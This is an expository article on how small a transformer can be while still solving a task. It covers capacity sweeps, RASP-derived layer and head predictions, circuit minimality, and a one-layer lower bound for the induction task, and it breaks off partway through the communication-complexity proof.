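# The smallest transformer that solves a task: finding the minimum depth and head count, and what capacity cutoffs reveal about learned algorithms

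## Layers, heads and three meanings of "smallest"

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and computes a prediction at each place in the sequence, usually of the next symbol. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and today's large language models are based on it. Those models have dozens of layers, but a far smaller transformer can be enough for a narrow, well-defined task, such as adding two numbers or checking that brackets match. To find out how small, researchers usually run a capacity sweep. They train transformers with different numbers of layers and attention heads (the units that carry information from one place in the sequence to another) on the same task and record which ones reach a target accuracy. Accuracy often stays low until the model reaches a certain size, called the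 capacity cutoff, and then jumps.

Most of the interest in very small models comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it carries out. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found it most fruitful to start with the simplest models and work upwards. They studied transformers of at most two layers, when GPT-3 had 96. Shrinking a model can also help researchers find an unknown algorithm. In *From Black Box to Bijection* (2025), researchers trained a transformer on the zeta map, a rule from combinatorics that turns one up-and-down lattice path into another. Their first model had four encoder and four decoder layers with eight heads each, and reached 99% accuracy. They then cut it to one encoder layer, one decoder layer and one head, and it still learned the map with 100% accuracy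 on paths of one fixed length. They hypothesized that the model carries out a definite algorithm, and that a person can recover it once the model is simple enough.

A capacity cutoff seems to offer a quicker way to learn about the algorithm a transformer has learned. If a one-layer model fails at a task and a two-layer model succeeds, perhaps the task takes two steps. How much we can infer this way depends on what layers and heads can do.

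### From tokens to a prediction

The input is a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary such as words, digits or signs. A table of weights, the embedding, assigns each token a vector. A second vector, the positional encoding, marks the token's place in the sequence, and the model adds the two. The model's width is the number of entries in the resulting vector.

From then on, each position has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them, so earlier information persists unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it.

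A standard layer has two parts. The attention heads come first and move information between positions. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms the vector at each position separately, with the same weights everywhere:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at a position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Depth is the number of layers the model applies in sequence. A model of depth zero has no attention, so it can use only the current token to predict the next one.

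An attention head multiplies the vector $x_i$ at each position by three matrices of weights, which gives a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ and converts the results into weights that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{head}_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

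Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Vaswani and colleagues divided by its square root because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where training almost stalls. The matrix $W_O$ writes the weighted average back into the residual stream. In a model that predicts the next token, a mask restricts $j$ to the current and earlier positions. Position $i$ "attends to" position $j$ when the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is large.

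### One head worked by hand

Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, used a task small enough to work through by hand. The input is a string of numbers and plus signs, and after every plus sign the model must output the most recent even number. For the input "4 7 +", the answer is 4.

This example uses a model of width 2 with one head, no MLP, and weights chosen for convenience rather than trained. The first entry of each token's vector is 1 for numbers and −1 for the plus sign, and the second is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. The positional encoding is zero. $W_K$ and $W_O$ leave a vector unchanged, $W_V$ doubles it, and $W_Q$ turns a vector $(a, b)$ into $(0, -3a)$. The query at the plus sign is then $(0, 3)$, which gives a high score to the key of any even number because that key's second entry is positive.

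| Token | Vector and key | Score (query · key) | Score ÷ √2 | Softmax weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 0.88 | (2, 2) |
| 7 | (1, −1) | −3 | −2.12 | 0.01 | (2, −2) |
| + | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | (−2, 0) |

The weighted average of the values is about (1.58, 1.74). Adding it to the vector already at the plus sign, (−1, 0), gives (0.58, 1.74). If the output matrix scores each token by the dot product of this result with the token's own vector, then 4 scores 2.32, the plus sign −0.58 and 7 −1.16. The softmax then assigns the correct answer, 4, a probability of 92%.

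These weights would fail if the input contained two even numbers, because nothing in them favours the later one. Mahajne and Moldwin trained a model that solves this with positional encodings. It too has one layer, one head and a width of 2, but its vocabulary has 12 tokens, it reads up to eight positions at a time, and it includes an MLP. Over 20,000 training steps, its error rate after plus signs fell from about 90% to near zero. Its keys for even numbers score higher against a plus-sign query than its keys for odd numbers, and later positions raise the score further. Because every vector has two entries, Mahajne and Moldwin could plot each stage of the computation in two dimensions without losing information. They examined only one trained model, from one seed (the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data), so another run might arrange the points differently.

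### Heads work side by side, layers in sequence

One head gives each position one weighted average. If a position needs one fact from the second token and another from the fifth, a single head that attends to both mixes them. Vaswani and colleagues gave this averaging as their reason for using several heads per layer, each with its own matrices. Their design divides the width among the heads, so with a width of 512 and eight heads, each head works with vectors of 64 entries. Adding heads at a fixed width therefore produces more separate averages, but makes each one narrower.

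Elhage and colleagues showed that the output of an attention layer is simply the sum of what its heads produce independently. Leaving out the MLP, and writing $x^{(0)}$ for the residual stream at all positions before the first layer, the first two layers compute

$$x^{(1)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_h h(x^{(0)}), \qquad x^{(2)} = x^{(1)} + \sum_g g(x^{(1)})$$

Every first-layer head $h$ takes the same input, $x^{(0)}$, so none can use another's output, however many heads there are. A second-layer head $g$ can use the first layer's outputs because its input, $x^{(1)}$, contains them. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and it can happen through the later head's queries, keys or values.

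In query composition, the earlier head changes what the later head matches against. It might fetch a name, which the later head then finds elsewhere in the sequence. In key composition, the earlier head changes how other positions match. It might copy each token's identity into the next position, so that the later head can find a position by the token before it. Models use this arrangement in the induction task, where they must predict the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Value composition changes the information the later head moves but not its attention pattern. If two heads that each attend to the previous token are composed this way, they carry information from two tokens back.

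Elhage and colleagues point out that without composition, a two-layer attention-only model is just a one-layer model with more heads. A second layer can replace an extra first-layer head by not using the first layer's output, as long as the residual stream has room, but an extra first-layer head cannot replace a second layer when one lookup depends on the result of another. Adding an MLP to the first layer does not remove this limit within the layer, because the MLP acts after the heads and on only one position at a time.

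*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) reports experiments in which models predicted the output of pseudorandom number generators. A model with eight heads in a single layer had a far higher loss (a measure of prediction error) than a model with four layers of four heads, even though the four-layer model had fewer parameters. On a generator with a small modulus, however, one layer was enough to reach 98.6% accuracy by the 512th token.

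### Three minimums

"The smallest transformer that solves the task" can mean three things, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

The smallest representable size is the size of the smallest model that can solve the task with some setting of its weights, whether or not training would find that setting. A construction, which is an explicit setting of weights like the one for "4 7 +", proves that a size is sufficient, but a smaller model might also work. A lower bound rules that out by proving that no smaller model can solve the task, whatever its weights.

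Lower bounds hold only under stated conditions. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do. Several of these replace softmax attention with "hard" attention, in which a head copies from exactly one position. Under those theories, a transformer cannot solve the majority task (do more than half of the input bits equal 1?). Altabaa and colleagues trained ordinary small transformers on this task, and the models learned it and still worked on inputs longer than any in training. The proofs are valid, but they apply to hard attention rather than the softmax attention these models used. Lower bounds on depth also depend on width. If width can grow with input length, a transformer can gather the entire sequence at one position and leave the rest of the computation to the MLP, so a limit on depth restricts it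 much less.

The smallest trained size is the size of the smallest model that reaches the target accuracy under a stated training procedure. A capacity sweep measures it, and the result depends on both the task and the procedure, including the data, the optimizer, the number of steps and seeds, and the pass mark. When testing learning at a fixed input length, Altabaa and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least one of five seeds reached 90% on a scale where guessing scores 0. For a yes-or-no question with balanced answers, that means 95% of answers are correct. A stricter rule, such as requiring all five seeds to pass, could move the cutoff even if the architecture stayed the same.

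A trained model is itself a setting of the weights, so for the same architecture, inputs and pass mark, the smallest trained size can't be below the smallest representable size, though it can be well above it. Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions of failure came true much more often than predictions of success. They attribute part of this difference to constructions, which training isn't guaranteed to find. According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), one possible reason is that a rugged loss landscape keeps gradient descent, the standard training method, from reaching the right weights even when the model is large enough.

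The third minimum concerns a model that already works but is larger than necessary. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat a model as a graph, with components such as attention heads as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a part of this graph that performs a given task. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, they found a circuit of 26 heads for one grammatical task.

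The evidence for a circuit comes from ablation: removing or overwriting components and measuring how much worse the model performs. The crudest version sets a component's output to zero, which can mislead because later components may depend on the output's usual level. Wang and colleagues instead replaced each output with its average over a set of reference inputs, which removes the information that varies between inputs and keeps the rest. They asked whether the circuit alone performs as well as the full model (faithfulness), whether it includes everything the model uses for the task (completeness), and whether it is free of irrelevant parts (minimality).

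Minimality is the hardest of these to establish. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four grades of it in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a toy network with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. The network combines its components by exclusive or (XOR, written $\oplus$). The first component computes $x_2$, the second and third compute $x_1$, the fourth and fifth compute $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the sixth is always 0. The network's output always equals $x_2$ because two equal terms cancel under XOR.

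- The first five components form a "quasi-minimal" circuit: they give the right output, and removing at least one of them, for instance the first, spoils it.
- The first three are "locally minimal". Removing any one of them spoils the output, yet removing the second and third together does no harm.
- The second and fourth are "subset-minimal", since no smaller selection from that pair works.
- The first component alone is "cardinally minimal": no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer parts.

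Ablating components one at a time can leave a circuit with three parts when one would be enough. Checking every combination of components quickly becomes impossible in a real network. Adolfi and colleagues showed in 2025 that finding a minimal circuit is computationally intractable, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) leaves minimality out of its definition of a circuit for that reason.

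In practice, researchers settle for the smallest circuit they can find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) attached an on-off switch to every node and trained the switches to minimize both task loss and circuit size. They compared an ordinary transformer with one whose weights they had forced to be mostly zero. The two models predicted text equally well, but the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Since the tasks were the same, circuit size must depend on the model as well as the task.

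A search sometimes finds the theoretical minimum. *MINAR* (2026) searched the 18,240 connections of a graph network (not a transformer) trained to compute shortest paths, and recovered the 10-parameter circuit that earlier theory had predicted to be optimal. But in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), Muşat trained three 12-layer transformers with one head per layer on a task of chained lookups, traced the circuit in each by hand, and found that all three used four heads, although three are enough. A circuit can also contain fewer heads than the smallest model that trains successfully, because a large model's spare components may help during training and then play no part in the finished computation.

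### From a cutoff to a computation

Researchers often infer from a capacity cutoff, where accuracy jumps at size S, that the task needs a computation that only a model of size S or larger can perform. Adhikari (2025) reasons this way in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, about a task in which two names appear, one of them repeats, and the model must output the other. A one-layer model with one head gave each name a probability of about one half, while a model with two heads and the same number of parameters was right every time. Adhikari also inspected the attention patterns and concluded that a single head "cannot jointly encode the information required" to pick out the right name and copy it to the output. Muşat extends the argument to large language models, suggesting that tasks with a minimum depth might explain why some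 abilities appear only once models pass a certain size.

The inference combines two claims. The first is that the models smaller than S failed because no setting of their weights would have worked, which treats the smallest trained size as the smallest representable size. The second is that the model at S succeeds by using the computation that the smaller models could not perform. A sweep records only which models passed, so support for the second claim has to come from the circuit inside the successful model.

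## Reversing, counting and matching brackets: sizes predicted from written programs

A capacity sweep is easier to interpret when there is a predicted size to compare it with. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces a way to get such predictions by writing programs in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small language in which every operation corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. Anyone who solves a task in RASP can count the layers and heads the solution would use, then train transformers of that size and slightly smaller ones to see which succeed.

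### From a program to layers and heads

Every RASP program starts from two sequences, the input tokens and their indices (0, 1, 2, ...), and computes further sequences of the same length. An elementwise operation, such as adding 1 to every index, computes each entry only from entries at the same position and corresponds to the MLP. Weiss and colleagues put no real limit on elementwise operations, because a wide enough MLP can approximate practically any function.

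RASP moves information between positions with two operations. `select` compares each query with every key and marks the keys that pass a yes-or-no test. For each query, `aggregate` then averages the values at the marked positions. Suppose the keys are 0, 1, 2, the queries are 1, 2, 3, and the test is "key less than query". `select` marks one position for the first query, two for the second and three for the third. If the values are 10, 20 and 30, the averages are 10, 15 and 20. Together, the two operations act as an attention head that divides all its weight evenly among the selected positions. RASP has no loops that run longer on longer inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

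Compilation turns each `aggregate` into an attention head and places it in a later layer than any head whose output it uses. Each elementwise operation goes into the MLP of the earliest layer where its inputs are available. Two `aggregate` operations in the same layer can share a head if they use the same selection. This gives the number of layers, L, and the head count, H, which is the largest number of heads any layer needs. Compilation does not determine the transformer's weights or width.

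### Reversing a sequence

To reverse a sequence of n tokens, position i must fetch the token at position n − 1 − i. The program therefore has to find n first. On the input "abcd" it works as follows:

1. A first-layer head attends evenly to all four positions and averages a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere. Every position receives 1/4.
2. The first layer's MLP takes the reciprocal, 4, and subtracts 1 and the position's own index. The four positions now hold 3, 2, 1 and 0.
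3. A second-layer head uses these numbers as queries and the indices as keys. Position 0 attends only to position 3, position 1 only to position 2, and so on. Copying the tokens gives "dcba".

The second head's query depends on the first head's output (query composition), so the predicted size is two layers with one head each, written (2, 1). The prediction assumes that inputs vary in length. If every input had the same length, n would be a constant, each position's index would determine its query, and one layer would be enough.

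### Counting with one attention weight

In the histogram task, the model outputs how often each token occurs in the sequence, so "aba" becomes 2, 1, 2. A head can attend to every copy of the current token, but this alone doesn't count them, because attention averages the values it reads, and the average of two identical values is the same as the average of twenty.

The RASP program solves this with a beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), a marker placed before every input. Each position attends to all copies of its own token and also to BOS. The value at BOS is 1 and every other value is 0, so the head's output is simply the weight on BOS. If the token occurs c times, the head divides its attention among c + 1 positions, and

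$$w_{\text{BOS}} = \frac{1}{c+1}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{w_{\text{BOS}}} - 1$$

For the input "BOS a b a", each "a" puts a third of its attention on BOS, and the MLP computes 3 − 1 = 2. The "b" puts half its attention on BOS, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. The program needs one layer and one head.

| Count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on BOS | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.020 |

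Large counts are harder to tell apart. The weights for counts of 1 and 2 differ by 0.167, while those for 9 and 10 differ by only 0.009.

Trained models can also encode a token's count in the attention weight on BOS. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer, one-head models on sequences of ten tokens from an alphabet of 32. One model reached 99.9% accuracy with only two hidden units in its MLP, and its weight on BOS varied with the token's count. When they changed the share of BOS in an artificial input to the MLP, the predicted count changed too.

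Without BOS, position 0 holds an ordinary token, which may be a copy of the current one. The program still uses position 0 as its reference point, but adds a second head to correct the count. In "aba", the first head at each "a" selects both copies of "a", including the one at position 0. The weight on position 0 is 1/2, so the formula gives 1, which is one too few. At "b", the head selects "b" and position 0, and the formula correctly gives 1. The second head checks whether position 0 holds the same token as the current position, and returns 1 at each "a" and 0 at "b". Adding this to the first result gives the correct counts, 2, 1, 2. Neither head uses the other's output, so both fit in one layer and the predicted size is (1, 2).

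### Larger programs built from counts

The double histogram task asks how many distinct tokens occur as often as the current one. In "BOS a b b c", the tokens "a" and "c" both occur once, so each gets 2, while "b" gets 1. In the first layer, one head counts how often each token occurs and another marks its first occurrence. A second-layer head then selects the first occurrences of tokens with the same count as the current one and counts them, again using BOS. The predicted size is (2, 2), although the second layer needs only one head.

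In the most-frequent task, the model lists the distinct tokens from most to least frequent and breaks ties by original position. The program counts tokens and marks duplicates in the first layer, then uses two more layers to sort by count, for a size of (3, 2).

In the bracket tasks, the transformer outputs a label after every symbol. The label is T if the brackets so far balance, P if further brackets could still balance them, and F if nothing can. For "()())" the labels are P, T, P, T, F. With one type of bracket (Dyck-1), the first layer uses two averages to compute the balance of opening and closing brackets up to each position. The second layer checks whether the balance was ever negative. The two averages use the same selection and can share a head, so the size is (2, 1).

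Dyck-2 has two types of bracket, so the program must also check that each closing bracket has the same type as the opening bracket it closes. Weiss and colleagues predicted three layers with one head each, but this required adding an operation to RASP that picks the highest-scoring of the selected positions, as softmax attention can. Without this operation, their program needs four layers and up to two heads per layer.

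### A sweep around the prediction

Weiss and colleagues trained transformers at up to four sizes for each task, leaving out sizes with zero layers or zero heads. Each size has its own purpose:

- (L, H) tests whether the predicted size is enough. It also shows that the training procedure can succeed at the task, without which a smaller model's failure would mean little.
- (L, H−1) removes one head per layer and keeps the depth. The width stays at 256, so the remaining heads become wider, and a fall in accuracy can't be due to narrower heads.
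- (L−1, H) removes a layer. This also removes that layer's heads and weights, so a fall in accuracy could have several causes.
- (L−1, 2H) removes a layer but doubles both the heads per layer and the width. The model has at least as many heads in total as the predicted one, each head is as wide as before, and the layers contain more weights overall. If it still fails, a shortage of heads or parameters is an unlikely cause, and depth becomes the main suspect.

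Weiss and colleagues trained each model for 100 epochs on 50,000 sequences of up to 100 tokens. They trained each size four times, once for every combination of two learning rates and two decay rates. Accuracy is the share of output tokens the model predicted correctly. To test whether the predicted size was enough, they reported the best of the four runs, since one success proves that a size can work. To compare sizes, they reported averages.

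| Task | Predicted (L, H) | Best run at (L, H) | Average at (L, H) | Average at (L, H−1) | Average at (L−1, H) | Average at (L−1, 2H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | (2, 1) | 99.99% | 99.9% | – | 23.1% | 41.2% |
| Histogram with BOS | (1, 1) | 100% | – | – | – | – |
| Histogram without BOS | (1, 2) | 99.97% | 99.9% | 91.9% | – | – |
| Double histogram | (2, 2) | 99.58% | 99.0% | 73.5% | 40.5% | 83.5% |
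| Most frequent | (3, 2) | 95.99% | 93.9% | 92.1% | 84.0% | 90.2% |
| Dyck-1 | (2, 1) | 99.67% | 99.3% | – | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Dyck-2 | (3, 1) | 99.85% | 99.7% | – | 98.8% | 94.1% |

Reverse has the clearest cutoff. Accuracy falls from 99.9% to 23.1% with one layer fewer, and doubling the heads and width raises it only to 41.2%. All four one-layer runs with a single head failed, because with an average of 23.1%, none can have scored above 92.4% (4 × 23.1%).

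The double histogram results are harder to interpret. Accuracy falls to 73.5% with one head fewer and to 40.5% with one layer fewer. Doubling the heads and width of the shallower model raises accuracy to 83.5%, recovering 43 of the 58.5 points lost. Most of the fall therefore came from having too few heads or too little width, and only the remaining 15.5 points suggest a need for depth. Because the control doubles heads and width together, it can't show which of them helped. The 83.5% is also an average, which could come from four similar runs or from three perfect runs and one at 34%. In the second case, one layer would count as enough if the model were judged by its best run.

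The most-frequent task has no sharp cutoff, and even a model of the predicted size averages only 93.9% accuracy. Accuracy on the bracket tasks barely falls when a layer is removed. On both bracket tasks, the model with doubled heads and width did worse than the smaller model of the same depth. A larger model can in principle ignore its extra heads and width, so this difference must come from training.

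The data may explain why one layer does so well on Dyck-1. A model that tracks only the current balance labels most prefixes correctly. It mislabels a prefix when the balance was negative earlier and has since recovered, as in "())(", where the balance is 0 but the right label is F. Weiss and colleagues generated bracket sequences with a bias towards legal prefixes, so cases like this were probably uncommon.

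Measuring exact-match accuracy instead of per-token accuracy could also make these models look much further apart. If errors were independent, a model with 96.9% accuracy per token would get only about 21% of 50-token sequences entirely correct, compared with 70% for a model with 99.3%. Errors on brackets probably cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide.

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a later language and compiler inspired by RASP, offers a concept that helps describe the problem with rare cases. A program is "minimal" with respect to a training set if removing any part would change its predictions on that set. The paper proves that when a program is not minimal, some weights of the compiled model can change freely without affecting any training prediction. If no training sequence contained a negative balance that later recovered, the second layer of the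 Dyck-1 program could be removed without changing any training prediction, so training would not favor learning it.

### Why the program gives only an upper bound

A RASP program is one way to solve a task, so it gives an upper bound on the layers and heads a transformer needs, provided the model is wide and precise enough, but a smaller program may exist.

If the alphabet is fixed, a smaller program can compute the histogram without BOS. A single head attends evenly to every position. For each letter, it averages a sequence that is 1 where the letter occurs and 0 elsewhere. It also averages a sequence that is 1 only at position 0. For "aba", the averages are 2/3 for "a", 1/3 for "b" and 1/3 for position 0. Dividing a letter's average by the position 0 average gives the letter's count, which is 2 for "a" and 1 for "b". All the averages use the same selection, so they share one head under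 RASP's rules, and the size is (1, 1) instead of (1, 2).

The MLP doesn't even need to divide. If a letter occurs c times in a sequence of length n, the model can score each possible answer k as

$$s_k = 2k\cdot\frac{c}{n} - k^2\cdot\frac{1}{n} = \frac{c^2-(k-c)^2}{n}$$

This score is highest at k = c, and the output matrix can compute it directly from the two averages c/n and 1/n. The MLP only has to pick out the current letter's average, which takes about one hidden unit per letter, and the models in the sweep had 512 hidden units for 26 letters. A model with one layer and one head can therefore represent the task, if we ignore layer normalization, a rescaling step that most real transformers include. Trained models of this size averaged only 91.9%, so the cutoff between one head and two most likely comes from training rather than from a limit of the architecture.

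Behrens and colleagues call the first way of counting relation-based, because the head compares pairs of tokens, and the second inventory-based, because the MLP stores the whole alphabet. With BOS, relation-based counting needs only one hidden unit. Without BOS, their softmax models came close to 100% accuracy only when the MLP had roughly as many hidden units as the alphabet had letters. When they removed the softmax, so that the weights no longer had to sum to 1, one hidden unit was enough even without BOS. They present their one-head solution as evidence against a RASP prediction that a one-head model needs BOS, but the RASP program showed only that two heads are enough, which doesn't rule out one.

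The same averages also determine the answer to the double histogram task, since letters with equal counts have equal averages. A single layer with one head could therefore solve the task if its MLP had enough hidden units, though it is unclear whether 512 are enough. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) gives a construction for a related problem, finding the most frequent token. It uses one head that attends evenly, followed by an MLP whose hidden size grows with the square of the alphabet size. A model with a larger MLP can therefore need fewer layers or heads for the same task, and a prediction that counts only layers and heads leaves out this trade-off.

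Compilers can also make the bound looser than the program requires. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* used a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, and reports that the compiler's rules for assigning operations to layers often produce more layers than necessary. Program depth and transformer depth can correspond exactly for some more restricted languages. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) cites a theorem that programs of depth k in C-RASP, a language based on counting, match fixed-precision transformers of depth k.

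### Whether trained models follow the program

Weiss and colleagues also compared their trained models' attention patterns with those of the programs. The patterns clearly matched only for the histogram with BOS, and for most tasks they matched partially at best. In the model trained to reverse sequences, the second-layer head attended from each position to its mirror image, as in the program. The first-layer head favoured the last position, whereas the program's spreads its attention evenly. This may be another way to find the length, since the last index is n − 1. A model of the predicted size can therefore succeed while computing at least part of the answer differently from the program.

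To check that models of the predicted size could carry out the programs, Weiss and colleagues trained some with an extra penalty for attention patterns that differed from the program's. They trained one model for each of three tasks (double histogram, most-frequent and sorting) for 250 epochs. All three reached at least 99% accuracy and learned attention patterns similar to those of their programs. The most-frequent model reached 99.9%, compared with 95.99% for the best run without the penalty, so the earlier shortfall came from training, not the model's size.

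In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) constrained a transformer's weights so that they could convert the trained model directly into Python code. They tried different numbers of layers, heads and MLPs on the RASP tasks, with sequences of at most 8 tokens, or 16 for brackets. Their best model for reverse had three layers with eight heads each and reached 99.79% accuracy, although the RASP program needs only two layers with one head each. Their best model for double histogram had three layers with four heads each and reached 98.40%. They reported the most accurate model for each task rather than the smallest one that passed, so these sizes are not cutoffs. They mainly blame optimization for the failure to learn compact solutions, since for many of the tasks a person can write a perfect program that the training method doesn't find.

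In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated ordinary trained transformers into RASP-like programs, then removed as many lines as they could while keeping the predictions the same on at least 90% of inputs. On algorithmic tasks, this worked for the models that still succeeded on inputs up to three times longer than those in training, but not for the others. They translated two models trained to find the most frequent token, both with four heads per layer. The one-layer model's program had 56 lines, and the four-layer model's had 16,201,616. Both shrank to equivalent three-line programs that average the tokens and choose the one with the largest share, so the four-layer model had learned an algorithm that fits in one layer.

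## The induction task: why one layer is not enough

A RASP program can show that a model size is enough for a task, but not that a smaller model would fail. For the induction task, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) also prove that a smaller model would fail, in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. They define the task on a sequence of n tokens. At each position, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that came right after it, or a "none" symbol, ⊥, if the current token has not occurred before. For "c a b d a" the outputs are ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, b, because "b" followed the earlier "a". The same rule helps a language model complete a name or phrase that has already appeared in a text.

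### Two heads, one after the other

Two layers with one head each can solve the task. In the first layer, every position attends to the one before it and copies that token into its own residual stream, labelled as "previous token" so that later layers don't confuse it with the position's own token. The second-layer head uses the current token as its query and the "previous token" labels as its keys. At the last position of "c a b d a", the query is "a":

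| Position | Token | Previous token, written by layer 1 | Does it match the query "a"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | – | no |
| 2 | a | c | no |
| 3 | b | a | yes |
| 4 | d | b | no |
| 5 | a | d | no |

The head attends to position 3 and copies the token there, "b". If "a" had occurred several times, several positions would match, and a small preference for later positions would pick the most recent.

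This is key composition, since the first head changes what the second head's keys contain. Without the first layer, the key at position 3 depends only on the token "b" and the number 3. It is the same whether "b" follows "a" or "z", so no head can use it to find the token that came after "a". Models whose residual stream contains positions can instead use query composition, which also takes two layers. A first-layer head finds the earlier "a" and copies its position, 2, and a second-layer head then attends to position 3.

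Elhage and colleagues discovered the key-composition circuit in 2021, in two-layer attention-only models trained on text, and named its second head an induction head. The heads still attended to the right positions when tested on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated random sequences. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching) and raises that token's probability (copying). They studied 34 transformers and found that the one-layer models never formed induction heads, while deeper models formed them abruptly early in training, during the same period in which the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

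### One layer and two layers in training

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) compared one-layer and two-layer models on a synthetic task. The character sequences followed the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare's plays, except after a few "trigger" characters. Within a sequence, the same character always followed a given trigger, but that character changed from sequence to sequence, so the model could learn it only from the trigger's first occurrence. A two-layer model with one head per layer predicted these characters with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

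The attention patterns of the two-layer model matched the circuit above, though the data affected what the second head learned. With fixed triggers, the head was active only after those characters. With varying triggers, it was active on every repeated character, and the rest of the model determined whether the retrieved information was used.

*Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) reports a larger sweep on a task that requires the same kind of lookup as induction. The models read pairs of tokens, such as "A 6 I 9 C 7", and must then give the second token of a pair when they see the first, for several pairs per sequence. The vocabulary had 8,192 tokens, and the sequences had 64 to 512 tokens with 4 to 64 pairs. Two-layer transformers solved the hardest setting even at the smallest width, 64. One-layer transformers failed at every width from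 64 to 2,048, recalling about one pair per sequence on average, and extra width made no difference. Okpekpe and Orvieto used three seeds and searched for the best learning rate for each configuration, so a bad seed or learning rate is unlikely to explain the failures.

A bump in the training loss alone doesn't show that a model has learned the induction task. Olsson and colleagues had found that a visible bump accompanies the formation of induction heads, but Okpekpe and Orvieto saw a similar bump in a one-layer transformer whose accuracy did not improve. They suggest that the model was starting to form an induction head but lacked the layers to use it.

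### The INDEX problem

These experiments show that one-layer models fail under particular training procedures. Sanford and colleagues converted the transformer into a two-party communication protocol to prove a limit that holds for any weights.

In the INDEX problem, Alice holds a string of k bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and Bob holds a number $i^*$ between 1 and k. Alice doesn't know $i^*$, and Bob can't send her anything. She sends him one message, and he must then name the bit $f_{i^*}$.

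Alice must send at least k bits. With only k − 1 bits, she would have at most $2^{k-1}$ different messages for $2^k$ possible strings, so two different strings would share a message. Those strings differ in at least one place. If Bob's number picks out that place, he gives the same answer for both strings, which is wrong for one of them.

The next step is to write an INDEX problem as an induction problem. The alphabet has three symbols, 0, 1 and "?". Alice's bits go in the even positions. Bob fills the odd positions with 0, except that he puts "?" just before the bit he wants. A final "?" ends the sequence:

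$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2 \cdots e_k\, f_k\, ?$$

Here $e_i$ is "?" when $i = i^*$ and 0 otherwise, and the length is n = 2k + 1. Suppose Alice holds 1010 and Bob wants the third bit. The sequence is "0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 0 ?". The correct induction output at the last position is the token that followed the previous "?", which is 1, Alice's third bit. Any transformer that solves induction therefore also solves INDEX, provided that Alice and Bob can run it together.

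### What Alice has to send

Neither of them knows the whole sequence, but for a one-layer transformer they don't need to. At the last position, a head computes a weighted average, and its sums split into Alice's positions and Bob's:

$$Y = \frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

$Z_A$ is the sum of the exponentiated attention scores at Alice's positions, and $A$ is the sum of the values there, each multiplied by its exponentiated score. $Z_B$ and $B$ are the same sums over Bob's positions, which include the final "?".

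Alice can compute her sums alone. Each score depends on the query at the last position, which always holds "?", and on the key of one of her own tokens. She then sends Bob two things for each head:

$$r = \frac{A}{Z_A}, \qquad s = \log Z_A$$

The first is a vector with m entries, where m is the embedding dimension, and the second is a single number. Bob recovers the head's output as

$$Y = \frac{r e^{s} + B}{e^{s} + Z_B}$$

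He then carries out the rest of the layer himself and reads off the answer.

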